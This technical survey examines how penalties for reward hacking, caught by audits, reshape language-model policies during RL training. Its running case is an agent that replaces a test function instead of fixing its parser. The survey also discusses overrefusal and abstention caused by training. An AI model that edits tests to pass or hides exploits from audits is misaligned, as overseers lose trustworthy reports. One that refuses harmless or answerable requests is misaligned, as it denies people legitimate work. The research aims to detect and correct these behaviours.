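Auditing a trajectory by reading it usually requires finding the exploit, so recording its location takes little extra work. A hidden test suite gives only the verdict, but a judge could afterwards look for the turn containing the exploit in the few attempts that failed the audit. The developer can then apply the penalty to the 60 tokens that replace the test function and treat the rest of the attempt as an ordinary failure.

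In the date-parsing group, the trajectory-level rewards would then be three 1s and five 0s. After group normalization, honest passes have an advantage of +1.21 and failures −0.72. When the whole attempt received a reward of −10, these advantages were +0.50 and +0.24, so the separate penalty restores most of the contrast between a correct parser and a broken one. The penalty is added after normalization, so its size matters again. It also affects far fewer tokens, so it should produce a smaller gradient than the same penalty on the whole attempt, and gradient clipping should remove less of what the policy learns from other outputs.

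A precise penalty can still miss the decision that led to the exploit. If the policy settled on the plan at turn 28 and only the code at turn 31 is penalized, the policy may carry out the same plan in another way. Penalizing the written plan as well risks teaching the policy not to write it down, as in Google's training run that put pressure on written reasoning. Precision protects dates and comments from blame, but it doesn't broaden what the policy learns. The policy may learn only to avoid those 60 tokens, and the penalty doesn't determine which outputs gain the probability they lose.

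Cursor's targeted feedback shows the model what to do instead at the turn that went wrong. Cursor inserts a short hint into the context at that turn, such as a list of the available tools, and computes the probabilities the model gives each token with the hint present. It then trains the model without the hint toward those probabilities, for that turn only. Cursor describes using this for tool errors, coding style and communication, and gives no results for exploits. For the date-parsing agent, the hint could be a reminder to leave the tests alone and repair the parser. This would work only if the reminder makes the policy more likely to do so. If the policy still replaces the test function when given the hint, the new probabilities contain no better behavior for it to learn.

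## Tracking where the suppressed probability goes

A penalty lowers the probability of the output that the audit caught. Since probabilities sum to one, other outputs become more likely. These may be honest solutions, other versions of the exploit, or abandoned attempts. Which outputs gain probability depends not on the penalty but on what the policy already tends to do and which outputs its network represents similarly.

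### A penalty on one of four options

Suppose for simplicity that the policy chooses among whole behaviors instead of tokens. The network computes a score, or *logit*, $z_i$ for each option, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} 1-p_k & i=k\\ -p_i & i\neq k.\end{cases}$$

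An update with a negative advantage on option $k$ moves against this gradient. If $s$ is the learning rate times the size of the advantage, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_k = -s(1-p_k), \qquad \Delta z_i = +s\,p_i \quad (i\neq k).$$

Every other option's logit rises in proportion to its probability before the update. The table shows, for two policies, one update with $s=1$ that penalizes exploit A. Exploit B is a reworded version of A that the audit did not catch.

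| Option | Mixed policy, before | After | Policy that mostly uses B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Exploit A (penalized) | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Exploit B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Giving up | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Both exploits together | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

For the mixed policy, the penalty does some good, although B gains. For the other policy, the penalty makes exploits more common and honest work less common. For small steps, the relative change in an unpenalized option's probability is about

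$$s\Big(p_i + p_k - \sum_j p_j^2\Big).$$

The last sum is large when one option dominates. For the policy that mostly uses B, it is 0.42, so every unpenalized option below 0.32 loses probability, and only B gains.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect* and show that it is strongest when the distribution is already peaked and the penalized output is unlikely. A policy trained on its own samples is mostly penalized for outputs it was likely to produce, which limits the effect. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) confirmed this difference in training runs with Qwen3-4B, where penalties on likely tokens spread the distribution out and penalties on unlikely tokens concentrated it.

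Squeezing probability toward the most likely output can be harmless. On a problem the policy nearly always fails, the most likely output is an honest failure, so penalizing a rare exploit mostly leads to more honest failures. The danger is greatest when the most likely output is already an exploit and the audit catches a different one. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a related result for policies that put nearly all their probability on a few options. When a penalty makes one of these options less likely, the probability it loses goes mainly to the others. If they are all exploits, the penalty mostly moves probability from one exploit to another.

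### In GRPO, the rest of the group decides

The calculation above covers a penalty on its own. In GRPO, the advantages in a group sum to zero, which changes the result. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) derives the logit change for a sampled behavior as its advantage minus its probability times the sum of all advantages, with the whole difference multiplied by the learning rate. When that sum is zero, the second term disappears, and unsampled behaviors keep their logits. The suppressed probability then goes to the answers in the group that scored above the mean. As in the date-parsing group, these answers can include uncaught exploits, which get the same advantage as honest passes.

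If the developer adds a penalty after normalization, for example on only the 60 tokens that replace the test function, no positive advantages balance it. The softmax example describes this case better.

In both cases, the policy must already produce a good alternative. *ExPO* (2025) concludes that negative gradients alone are ineffective unless the model already gives correct outputs a high probability. The effect of one update also doesn't predict the effect of a whole run. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) warns that interactions with positive updates can change where the probability ends up as training continues.

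### Outputs with similar representations move together

So far, each option has had a logit of its own. In a real network the logits share parameters, so an update on one output also moves others directly. Ren and Sutherland give a general formula for this. Suppose an update with advantage $A$ trains output $y$ in context $x_u$. For one token and a small learning rate $\eta$, the log-probabilities in any other context $x_o$ change by approximately

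$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x_o) \approx \eta A\,\big(I-\mathbf{1}\pi_o^\top\big)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,\big(e_y-\pi_u\big).$$

Here $\pi_u$ and $\pi_o$ are the policy's probabilities in the two contexts, and $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 for the trained output and 0 elsewhere. The last factor is the softmax push derived above. The matrix $K$, the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, is the product of the gradients of the logits in the two contexts. It is large when the same parameters control the logits in both. The first factor keeps the probabilities summing to one. For long outputs, the effects of all trained tokens add up.

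Setting $K$ to the identity matrix in a single context gives back the simple example. The next table adds a similarity of 0.8 between two of the options and repeats the update on A for the mixed policy:

| Option | Before | No similarity | A resembles B | A resembles the honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Exploit A (penalized) | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
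| Exploit B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Giving up | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Both exploits together | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

If the network represents the two exploits similarly, the penalty also suppresses B, as the developer hopes. In this example, B's logit falls once the similarity exceeds one third. But if the caught exploit resembles honest work, honest work loses probability, B gains it, and the total exploit rate stays the same. The date-parsing agent could be in this situation, since most of its caught attempt was ordinary work.

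A network can represent two texts as similar even when their meanings differ. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen models, the models treated all text written by ChatGPT as closely related, however different its content. A penalty on an exploit can therefore also penalize unrelated answers that share its style.

The same experiments show how hard it can be to find the missing probability. Ren and Sutherland used DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on fixed pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Every type of answer they had chosen to track became less likely during DPO, including rephrasings that never appeared in training and the preferred answers themselves. The probability had gone to the output produced by always picking the most likely next token. That output's log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs.

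A developer who saves a few exploits and sees all of them become less likely could therefore miss one that is becoming more likely. It helps to also track the policy's current most likely output. Entropy, a common measure of how spread out the distribution is, is a poor substitute because it averages over the whole vocabulary. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) points out that this hides shifts among the most likely candidates.

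### Correct answers that lose probability

In the last column of the table, honest work loses probability, and something similar happens in real training. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this *lazy likelihood displacement*. Training makes a correct answer less likely, or barely more likely, even though the update rewards it.

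Researchers sampled eight answers to each of a set of math questions and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they started from the original model, took a single GRPO step, and measured how the log-probability of the correct answers changed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this log-probability fell for a significant portion of the questions. When they removed the negative advantages, many of the smallest gains became several times larger.

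Their analysis traces the effect to tokens in incorrect answers whose internal representations and prediction errors resemble those in correct answers. The questions with the smallest gains had incorrect answers that were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. In one, the policy had to count the odd primes below 30. It listed the primes correctly, then left out 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. The most damaging tokens to penalize included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which a correct answer also needs.

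Averaging over many attempts cancels blame on tokens unrelated to the outcome, but it works poorly when the policy sees few failures. *ANCORA* (2026) argues that GRPO concentrates its negative updates on the few bad outputs it happens to sample. The policy then learns to avoid those outputs instead of bad outputs in general, and correct answers that share structure with them lose probability. The problem could be worse with rare audits, which supply even fewer examples.

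Removing all penalties lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five math benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. Deng and colleagues instead give each token of an incorrect answer a score, the *negative token hidden reward*, for how much penalizing it would hurt the correct answers in the group. They then reduce the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold. Compared with GRPO, this method raised the benchmark average by 0.8 to 2.4 points across five combinations of model and training data, with the largest gain for a 3-billion-parameter model.

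The method has a weakness when applied to audits, because it protects whatever resembles the answers with good rewards. If a group contains one caught exploit and one uncaught exploit, the tokens that replace the test function appear in both, so the method would tend to exempt them. The developer should therefore audit the answers it uses for comparison.

### Collapse in search agents

On multi-turn tasks, displacement can cause a training run to collapse. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that answer questions using a search engine. In the run they describe in most detail, the probability of correct responses first stagnated, then declined steadily from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded, and the reward collapsed.

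Two conditions make this likely. First, incorrect responses resemble correct ones. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of the incorrect attempts retrieved the same documents as a correct attempt, so GRPO was penalizing a good first move. Second, the policy gives the incorrect responses a low probability, which enlarges their gradients. Search results contribute to the low probability because the policy would not have written that text, and each further round of search made the policy's next actions less likely. Once probabilities start to fall, the two conditions reinforce each other. During steps 120 to 140, the probability of the correct answers fell after a single update for more than half of the sampled questions.

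The proposed fix, LLDS, adds a loss term for responses with an advantage of zero or more. The term acts only when an action as a whole has become less likely, and only on the tokens responsible for the drop. Without it, all four tested models collapsed within 300 steps. Training remained stable with a weight of 0.2, but a weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse by only about 20 steps.

| Model | GRPO, best checkpoint before collapse | With LLDS |
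|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.312 | 0.360, or 0.440 with less protection for final answers |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

The scores are the average share of exact answers on seven question-answering benchmarks. The gain for the 7B base model is 37.1%. Deng and colleagues report a 45.2% gain for the 3B base model, but their scores imply 41%.

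LLDS would also protect uncaught exploits, because they have positive advantages. Even without the fix, a developer can use its diagnostic by tracking the log-probability of verified correct attempts, which began to fall long before the reward did. Early declines deserve attention because they can persist. In a DPO experiment, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three.

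### When the ordinary reward makes exploits grow

Between penalties, the cheap check keeps rewarding both honest passes and uncaught exploits. Moya and colleagues work out which of them gains. They divide outputs into correct answers $G$, exploits $H$, and rejected answers $N$, and assume that the check accepts every correct answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the check accepts an output, and $q$ the share of exploits among accepted outputs. For each group, let $\bar s$ be the gradient of its log-probability, the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely. If training follows the exact average gradient in tiny steps, the exploit share grows exactly when

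$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It can have either sign, and it is positive when the direction that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct answers. They call the second term *hack bias*. It is never negative, and it grows with the exploit share because common exploits contribute more to the gradient.

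In the simplest case, where each group has its own logit, the condition reduces to $p_H > p_G$, so the exploit share grows whenever exploits are more common than correct answers. A penalty that pushes exploits below that point would then have a lasting effect, since the ordinary reward would keep shrinking their share. But real policies share parameters, and the balance differs between problems. After Li and colleagues suppressed the exploit with a heavy penalty, it came back, possibly because it was still more likely than an honest pass on hard problems.

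A growing exploit share is not always a loss, because the probability of correct answers can rise at the same time if the check accepts more outputs overall. Correct answers become less likely only when $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$, where the dots denote rates of change. Moya and colleagues tested this in a contextual bandit, a problem with a single decision per prompt. The check accepted two thirds of the initial outputs, and acceptance rose in every case:

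| Initial exploit share | Initial hack bias | Initial leakage | Probability of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −1 | Rose throughout |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1 | Fell throughout |
| 30% | 1.2 | +1 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | 1.2 | −3 | Rose throughout |

The three cases that start at 30% differ only in the features of the rejected answers. So two policies with the same exploit rate can develop in opposite directions because they fail in different ways. A developer therefore can't judge how urgent an audit is from the exploit rate alone.

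### Why the cheap check cannot guide the correction

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee identifying exploits from ordinary training data without an audit. Two worlds can have the same prompts, policy and routine check, even though the correct answers in each are exploits in the other. The check accepts both kinds of answer, so the training records are identical, down to every reward and gradient. Any method that relies only on these records therefore makes the same update in both worlds. If that update makes only the exploits less likely in one world, it makes only the correct answers less likely in the other.

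The argument also applies to common regularizers. A penalty on the distance from a reference policy limits how much the exploit rate can change, but not in which direction. In the bandit, a penalty on the size of the reward gradient sometimes reduced exploits while preserving correct answers. Under one labeling, this happened only at the highest of four weights, and at fewer than a quarter of the recorded times. With the labels swapped, it happened only at the two lowest weights.

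This limits what can be guaranteed, but a method may still work for a given task. Someone who knows that replacing a test function is never legitimate has already ruled out one of the two worlds. That knowledge has to come from a source other than the routine reward, such as an audit.

### A correction that moves probability to correct answers

The simplest audit correction pushes down the probability of the exploits that the audit found. As in the table on similarity, this can also push down correct answers. Moya and colleagues avoid it by removing part of the correction. If $g$ is the gradient of the cheap reward and $h$ the gradient of the probability of audited exploits, the *projected audit correction* is

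$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g^\top h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. This direction is perpendicular to $g$, so to first order it leaves the acceptance rate alone. Accepted outputs are either correct answers or exploits, so whatever probability the correction takes from exploits must go to correct answers.

The correction must outweigh the regular reward's push toward exploits. The audits must also cover the exploits the policy uses, or at least yield a gradient that points in a similar direction. The guarantee doesn't extend to exploits the audit never recognizes, and it can fail if the check rejects some correct answers.

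Moya and colleagues then tested the correction on a language model. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace six digits according to a rule and write the resulting 12 digits. The cheap check looked only at the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was an exploit. After fine-tuning on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, the model trained for 20 rounds with 16 answers each. The table gives average results on new prompts from five runs:

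| Training | Share of accepted answers audited | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Plain audit correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected audit correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Plain audit correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected audit correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

With the smaller budget, the projected correction used an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. Projection mainly made learning faster. With full auditing, after five rounds, 85.0% of answers to a separate set of prompts were correct under the projected correction, compared with 65.6% under the plain correction, but the plain correction's final accuracy was at least as high.

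Random audits of a quarter of the accepted answers were enough here, whereas Li and colleagues found that random audits of a third failed, probably in part because the correction here was strong. Moya and colleagues computed it separately from GRPO's advantages and scaled it to be at least as long as the ordinary update, so group normalization could not shrink it. The task was also easier to correct because it had one known exploit, which made up more than half of the accepted answers at the start, so even a few audits per round usually found it.

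The model could already solve the task 30% of the time. If correct answers have almost no probability, the projected correction nearly vanishes, because it preserves the acceptance rate and suppressing exploits would lower that rate. On problems the policy cannot yet solve, the plain correction is better because it can replace exploits with honest failures.

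## Avoidance of topics, words and styles that came with the exploit

Even when an audit correctly identifies an exploit, the policy may learn to avoid other features of the attempt instead. The attempt that replaced the test function at turn 31 also dealt with dates, contained long comments, and had hundreds of other features, and the same penalty applied to all of them. Which features the policy learns to avoid depends on the other outputs in training, how the algorithm compares them, and what the network already represents.

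### How many cases identify a cause

Suppose 1,000 independent surface features each appear in 10% of outputs. One caught exploit then has about 100 of them, which leaves about 100 wrong explanations for the penalty besides the right one. Two caught exploits share about 10 of these features, and three share about 1.

Audited outputs without an exploit narrow the set further. If a feature appears in one of them, that feature alone doesn't cause a penalty. With $N$ features of frequency $p$, the expected number of candidates after $k$ catches and $m$ clean outputs is

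$$N\,p^k\,(1-p)^m.$$

When $p=0.1$, 22 clean outputs rule out as many candidates as one more caught exploit. After a single catch, 44 clean outputs leave about one candidate, as two more caught exploits would, but the clean outputs are much easier to collect.

Rare features are harder to rule out as the cause of the penalty. If a feature appears in only 1% of outputs, as date parsing might, a tenfold reduction takes about 230 clean outputs instead of 22. No number of clean outputs can rule out a feature that occurs only with the exploit, such as a comment the policy writes above every replaced test function. Unaudited outputs can mislead, because an uncaught exploit looks like a clean output and makes the exploit itself seem ruled out.

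A long trajectory has more features than a short answer. If it resembles seven short answers in a row, a feature that appears in 10% of answers appears in 52% of trajectories. Out of 1,000 such features, one catch then leaves about 520 as possible causes of the penalty, and narrowing them to one or two through catches alone would take ten catches in total. But each clean trajectory now rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so one catch and nine clean trajectories would be enough.

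### Training follows correlations

This calculation assumes a learner that rules out explanations. Gradient training instead makes every feature more or less common according to its correlation with the update. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be an output's score for some trait, for example 1 if it contains long comments and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ is 1, so the average trait level $T$ changes by

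$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

Long comments therefore become rarer whenever the outputs that contain them lose probability on balance, even if the reward doesn't depend on comments. The equation explains a change after the update has happened, but it doesn't predict later updates because the covariance changes with the policy.

A policy can learn to rely on the wrong feature even when every reward is correct. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, they tested the model with incorrect suggestions. If the suggestions in training had been correct at least half the time, the model followed almost every incorrect one. If they had been correct 10% or 25% of the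 time, changing the suggestion had almost no effect. Since 25% is chance with four options, the suggestions had to predict the reward better than chance, though not perfectly, for the model to learn to follow them.

A similar pattern appeared inside a 2-billion-parameter model during training on math problems. Internal features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Most of this change came in the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. If penalties work the same way, a developer who checks for surface effects only at the end of a run would find them long after most of the change had happened.

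### Comparing answers to one prompt partly protects its topic

The policy doesn't choose its prompts, so it can avoid a topic only by refusing, giving up early or working on something else. Whether an update pushes it that way depends on the baseline. Split the gradient of each answer's log-probability into a part $c$ that all sampled answers to the prompt share and a part $d_i$ of its own. The update is then

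$$\sum_i A_i(c+d_i) = c\sum_i A_i + \sum_i A_i d_i.$$

In GRPO and RLOO, the advantages for one prompt sum to zero, so the shared part, such as engaging with dates, drops out.

*REINFORCE++* (2025) normalizes advantages over the whole batch instead, and argues that this prevents overfitting to particular prompts. But the advantages for a single prompt then no longer need to sum to zero. Suppose that a batch has 32 prompts with eight answers each. The date-parsing group contains the caught exploit at −10, three passes and four failures, and half the answers to every other prompt pass. The normalized advantages for the date task are:

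| Attempt at the date task | Normalized within the group | Normalized over the batch |
|---|---|---|
| The caught exploit | −2.45 | −12.7 |
| Each other pass | +0.50 | +0.66 |
| Each failure | +0.24 | −0.55 |
| Sum of all eight | 0 | −12.9 |

With the batch baseline, whatever the eight attempts have in common receives a total push of −12.9. This makes answers that the policy didn't sample, such as a refusal, more likely. The penalty is also scaled down less, because a single outlier raises the standard deviation of 256 rewards less than that of eight. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update, so the effect on the topic would average out over enough samples, but a rare penalty may not provide enough.

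The cancellation in GRPO is only approximate. After the first optimizer step on a batch, clipping can remove the gradients of some answers and leave others. If the developer adds a penalty after normalization, its effect doesn't cancel either. If the policy refuses in some of the attempts, refusing is no longer a shared feature, so GRPO reinforces it whenever it scores above the group's mean.

Style has less protection because it varies within the group. If a fraction $q$ of the other attempts has the same habit as the caught one, and the habit is unrelated to their scores, the expected push on it is

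$$A_{\text{caught}}\,(1-q).$$

If the caught attempt has an advantage of −2.45, a habit it shares with 90% of the other attempts gets a net push of about −0.25, and one it shares with 10% gets about −2.2. The penalty therefore discourages unusual habits much more than common ones.

Such a habit can spread beyond the prompts on which it was trained. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins by OpenAI's models to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, this reward favored outputs with the creature words over outputs for the same problem without them. The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Unlike a rare penalty, this reward was positive and applied to many outputs, and reuse of model outputs as training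 data may have amplified the habit. But if the effect of a penalty spreads similarly, a penalty that discourages long comments on date tasks would make them rarer on other tasks too.

### Safety training that causes refusals of harmless requests

The largest body of evidence on this kind of avoidance comes from safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The model often learns to refuse harmless ones as well, which researchers call *overrefusal*.

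Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether the harmless parts of harmful training requests cause this avoidance. One training request was for instructions on breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents. GPT-4o rewrote it as a harmless request about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally. The researchers call such harmless remnants *refusal triggers*. They then reworded the triggers in three stages, and in the last, GPT-4o could leave out the filing cabinet.

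Before safety training, a Llama 3 model without safeguards refused 3.6% of the triggers. Supervised training on a mix of refusals and ordinary harmless requests raised this to 71.4%. The refusal rate was 70.6% after the first rewording, 64.3% after the second and 45.4% after the third. The model refused less often as requests moved further from the training wording, but it still refused far more often than before training, even when requests had lost much of their original content.

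Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples from the Alpaca dataset with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. They also ran both versions with PPO and a rule-based reward, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons between supervised training and reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the Llama 3 model refused harmless requests:

| Harmless requests | Before training | Supervised, Alpaca | Supervised, matched | PPO, Alpaca | PPO, matched |
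|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that look harmful (OR-Bench Hard) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| General requests (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

With PPO, the avoidance stayed much closer to the harmful topics. The model still answered every math problem but refused nearly all harmless requests that looked harmful, so a developer who tested only unrelated tasks such as math would have missed these refusals.

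The matched examples reduced refusals, including the intended refusals of harmful requests. In the PPO runs, the model failed to refuse 25.3% of harmful requests on one benchmark, compared with 8.2% with Alpaca. The examples' similarity to the triggers also mattered. When Xue and colleagues used the second-stage rewordings as harmless examples in supervised training, refusals on the Koala requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. For the date-parsing agent, the matched examples would be honest date tasks with long comments and legitimate edits to test files. Unrelated programming tasks would probably help much less.

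### One opening word

A single word can trigger a refusal. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, after supervised training on the safety dataset VLGuard. In that dataset, "what" opened more than 80% of the safe questions, and "share" occurred only in unsafe ones.

After safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.48% of harmless questions. When the researchers reworded the same questions to begin with "Share", it refused 91.76%. The original model refused 0.36% in both cases, so the effect came from safety training. Rewording could also make the trained model less cautious. It gave unsafe answers to only 0.23% of harmful questions as originally worded, but for 54.98% of them, at least one of three rewordings beginning with "What" got an unsafe answer.

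Chen and colleagues also tested a version that another group had trained with PPO on a different safety dataset, in which "what" was by far the most common opening. Starting a harmless question with "What" raised this version's refusal rate from about 39% to 79%. The same word thus made one model refuse less often and another more often, which suggests that its effect came from the training data.

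As a remedy, they used *machine unlearning*, which weakens what a model has learned from harmful data without training it on a fixed refusal. One version pushes the network's internal representation of harmful examples toward a random vector. Under it, a "Share" opening raised refusals only from 1.25% to 7.56%, and the "What" rewordings succeeded for 10.18% of harmful questions. Accuracy on ordinary image questions fell by roughly one to two points. The model answered 94% of harmful questions with irrelevant text rather than a refusal. Irrelevant answers may be acceptable for harmful requests, but an agent that responds to a difficult date task with irrelevant work has not learned to solve it honestly.

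### Words that developers would not think to check

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) measured how single words affect refusals in eight openly available models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Adding one unrelated harm word to the end of a harmful prompt that the models had answered raised refusals by 10 to 49 percentage points. In harmless prompts that the models had refused, replacing one word with a harmless synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing a word with little influence instead changed them by at most 2.

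Researchers ranked 71,583 words by how strongly each shifted Qwen3.5-4B's internal state toward refusal. For 40 test words, the ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with their actual effects on refusals on new prompts. The words that reduced refusals most included "poetic" and "whimsical". Educational and professional terms, which the researchers had expected to reduce refusals, did not. The rankings differed between models, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 between Qwen3.5-4B and the others.

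A developer who checks only dates and long comments could therefore miss the feature that the policy learned to avoid. But Zhang and colleagues note that their experiments don't show that safety training caused these effects. Comparing the same measurements before and after a penalty would come closer to showing whether it did.

### How much carries over to one audited penalty

These studies show that a network can attach a strong response to an irrelevant feature, but not that one penalty would produce refusal rates of 90%. The models saw many examples, and the correlations held throughout the data. In supervised training, every harmful example also came with the response the model should give, which an audited penalty doesn't provide.

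A rare penalty may become associated with more features than a large biased dataset would, but more weakly. When only one exploit is caught, dozens of features correlate with the penalty by accident, and later outputs can correct each of these associations. Across thousands of biased examples, most accidental correlations average out, but those caused by the bias remain. The same can happen in an audit program if developers audit mainly date tasks, or if their monitor recognizes an exploit only when a certain comment accompanies it. Catching more exploits then strengthens the false correlation.

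### Penalties for wrong answers can suppress right ones

More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning that penalizes wrong answers. A typical reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining (for example, "I don't know") and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If the model would be right with probability $q$, answering pays when

$$q-\lambda(1-q)>0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

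*TIAR* (2026) calculates that a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes abstaining worthwhile when the chance of being correct is below 50%. A penalty of 10 raises that threshold to 91%. Each penalty fixes one trade-off between errors and abstentions, so a developer who wants a different trade-off generally has to retrain or switch models, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes.

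The same incentive applies to the date-parsing agent. If it passes half of its attempts for a reward of 1 each, and audits catch an exploit in another 5% for a reward of −10 each, it averages a reward of 0, the same as it would get by always giving up. Some avoidance can therefore be a correct response to the reward.

Training can make a model avoid an action even where that action is worthwhile. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easier questions that it usually got right and harder ones that it usually got wrong. Answering everything would have lost reward on average, but answering the easier questions was clearly worthwhile. On 500 new questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten optimizer steps in all three runs. When forced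 to answer, the model was still correct 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

In a control experiment, Che and colleagues repeated the runs without the reward signal from the harder questions, and the median probability of answering the easier ones stayed at 1.000. The penalties on harder questions had therefore suppressed correct answers to easier ones. RLOO, the algorithm in these runs, cancels the training signal for whatever all responses to a prompt share, but not for the choice between answering and abstaining. Once training discouraged answering hard questions, the model also became less likely to answer easy ones, because it uses the same parameters for both.

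Recovery was slow because the gradient with respect to the answer-or-abstain choice contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of answering. As $p$ approaches zero, the reward can barely change it. The usual penalty on distance from the original model contains the same factor, so its pull back toward answering also disappears. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the median stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps before recovering.

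Group normalization adds a further distortion because it removes a penalty's size when all the other rewards in the group are equal. Once nearly every output abstains, GRPO behaves as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 1. With a penalty of 4.5, the developer wants answers only when the model is more than 82% confident, but training at this stage encourages them whenever it is more than 50% confident.

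Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found excessive abstention even with a penalty of 1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions:

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt to abstain when uncertain | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| +1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| +1 correct, 0 abstaining, −1 wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
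| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always had a positive advantage in those groups. In the runs with the smallest batches, the model ended up abstaining every time, which made all rewards in a group equal and stopped learning. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Abstaining also spread to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems not used in training, where abstentions rose from 2.1% to 28.1% and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. On school math problems, however, abstentions rose only to 3.0% and accuracy didn't fall.

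KARL rewards abstaining only if no answer in the group is correct, and penalizes it otherwise. It first trains on half of the data with the simple reward for correct answers, so that the policy doesn't stop attempting answers too early. When the first stage used only that simple reward, abstentions disappeared and never came back, because the policy no longer produced any for the second stage to reinforce. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also ties the reward for abstaining to the model's estimated ability on each question, and adjusts that reward during training if refusals become too common or too rare.

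Che and colleagues instead remove abstention from training. The policy must answer every question, and training also fits a separate confidence estimate, penalizing both overconfidence and underconfidence. The developer withholds low-confidence answers only after training. The method raised the share of questions with a released answer from 47% to about 80%. An agent could similarly attempt every task and report its confidence separately, though nobody has tested this against audited exploits.

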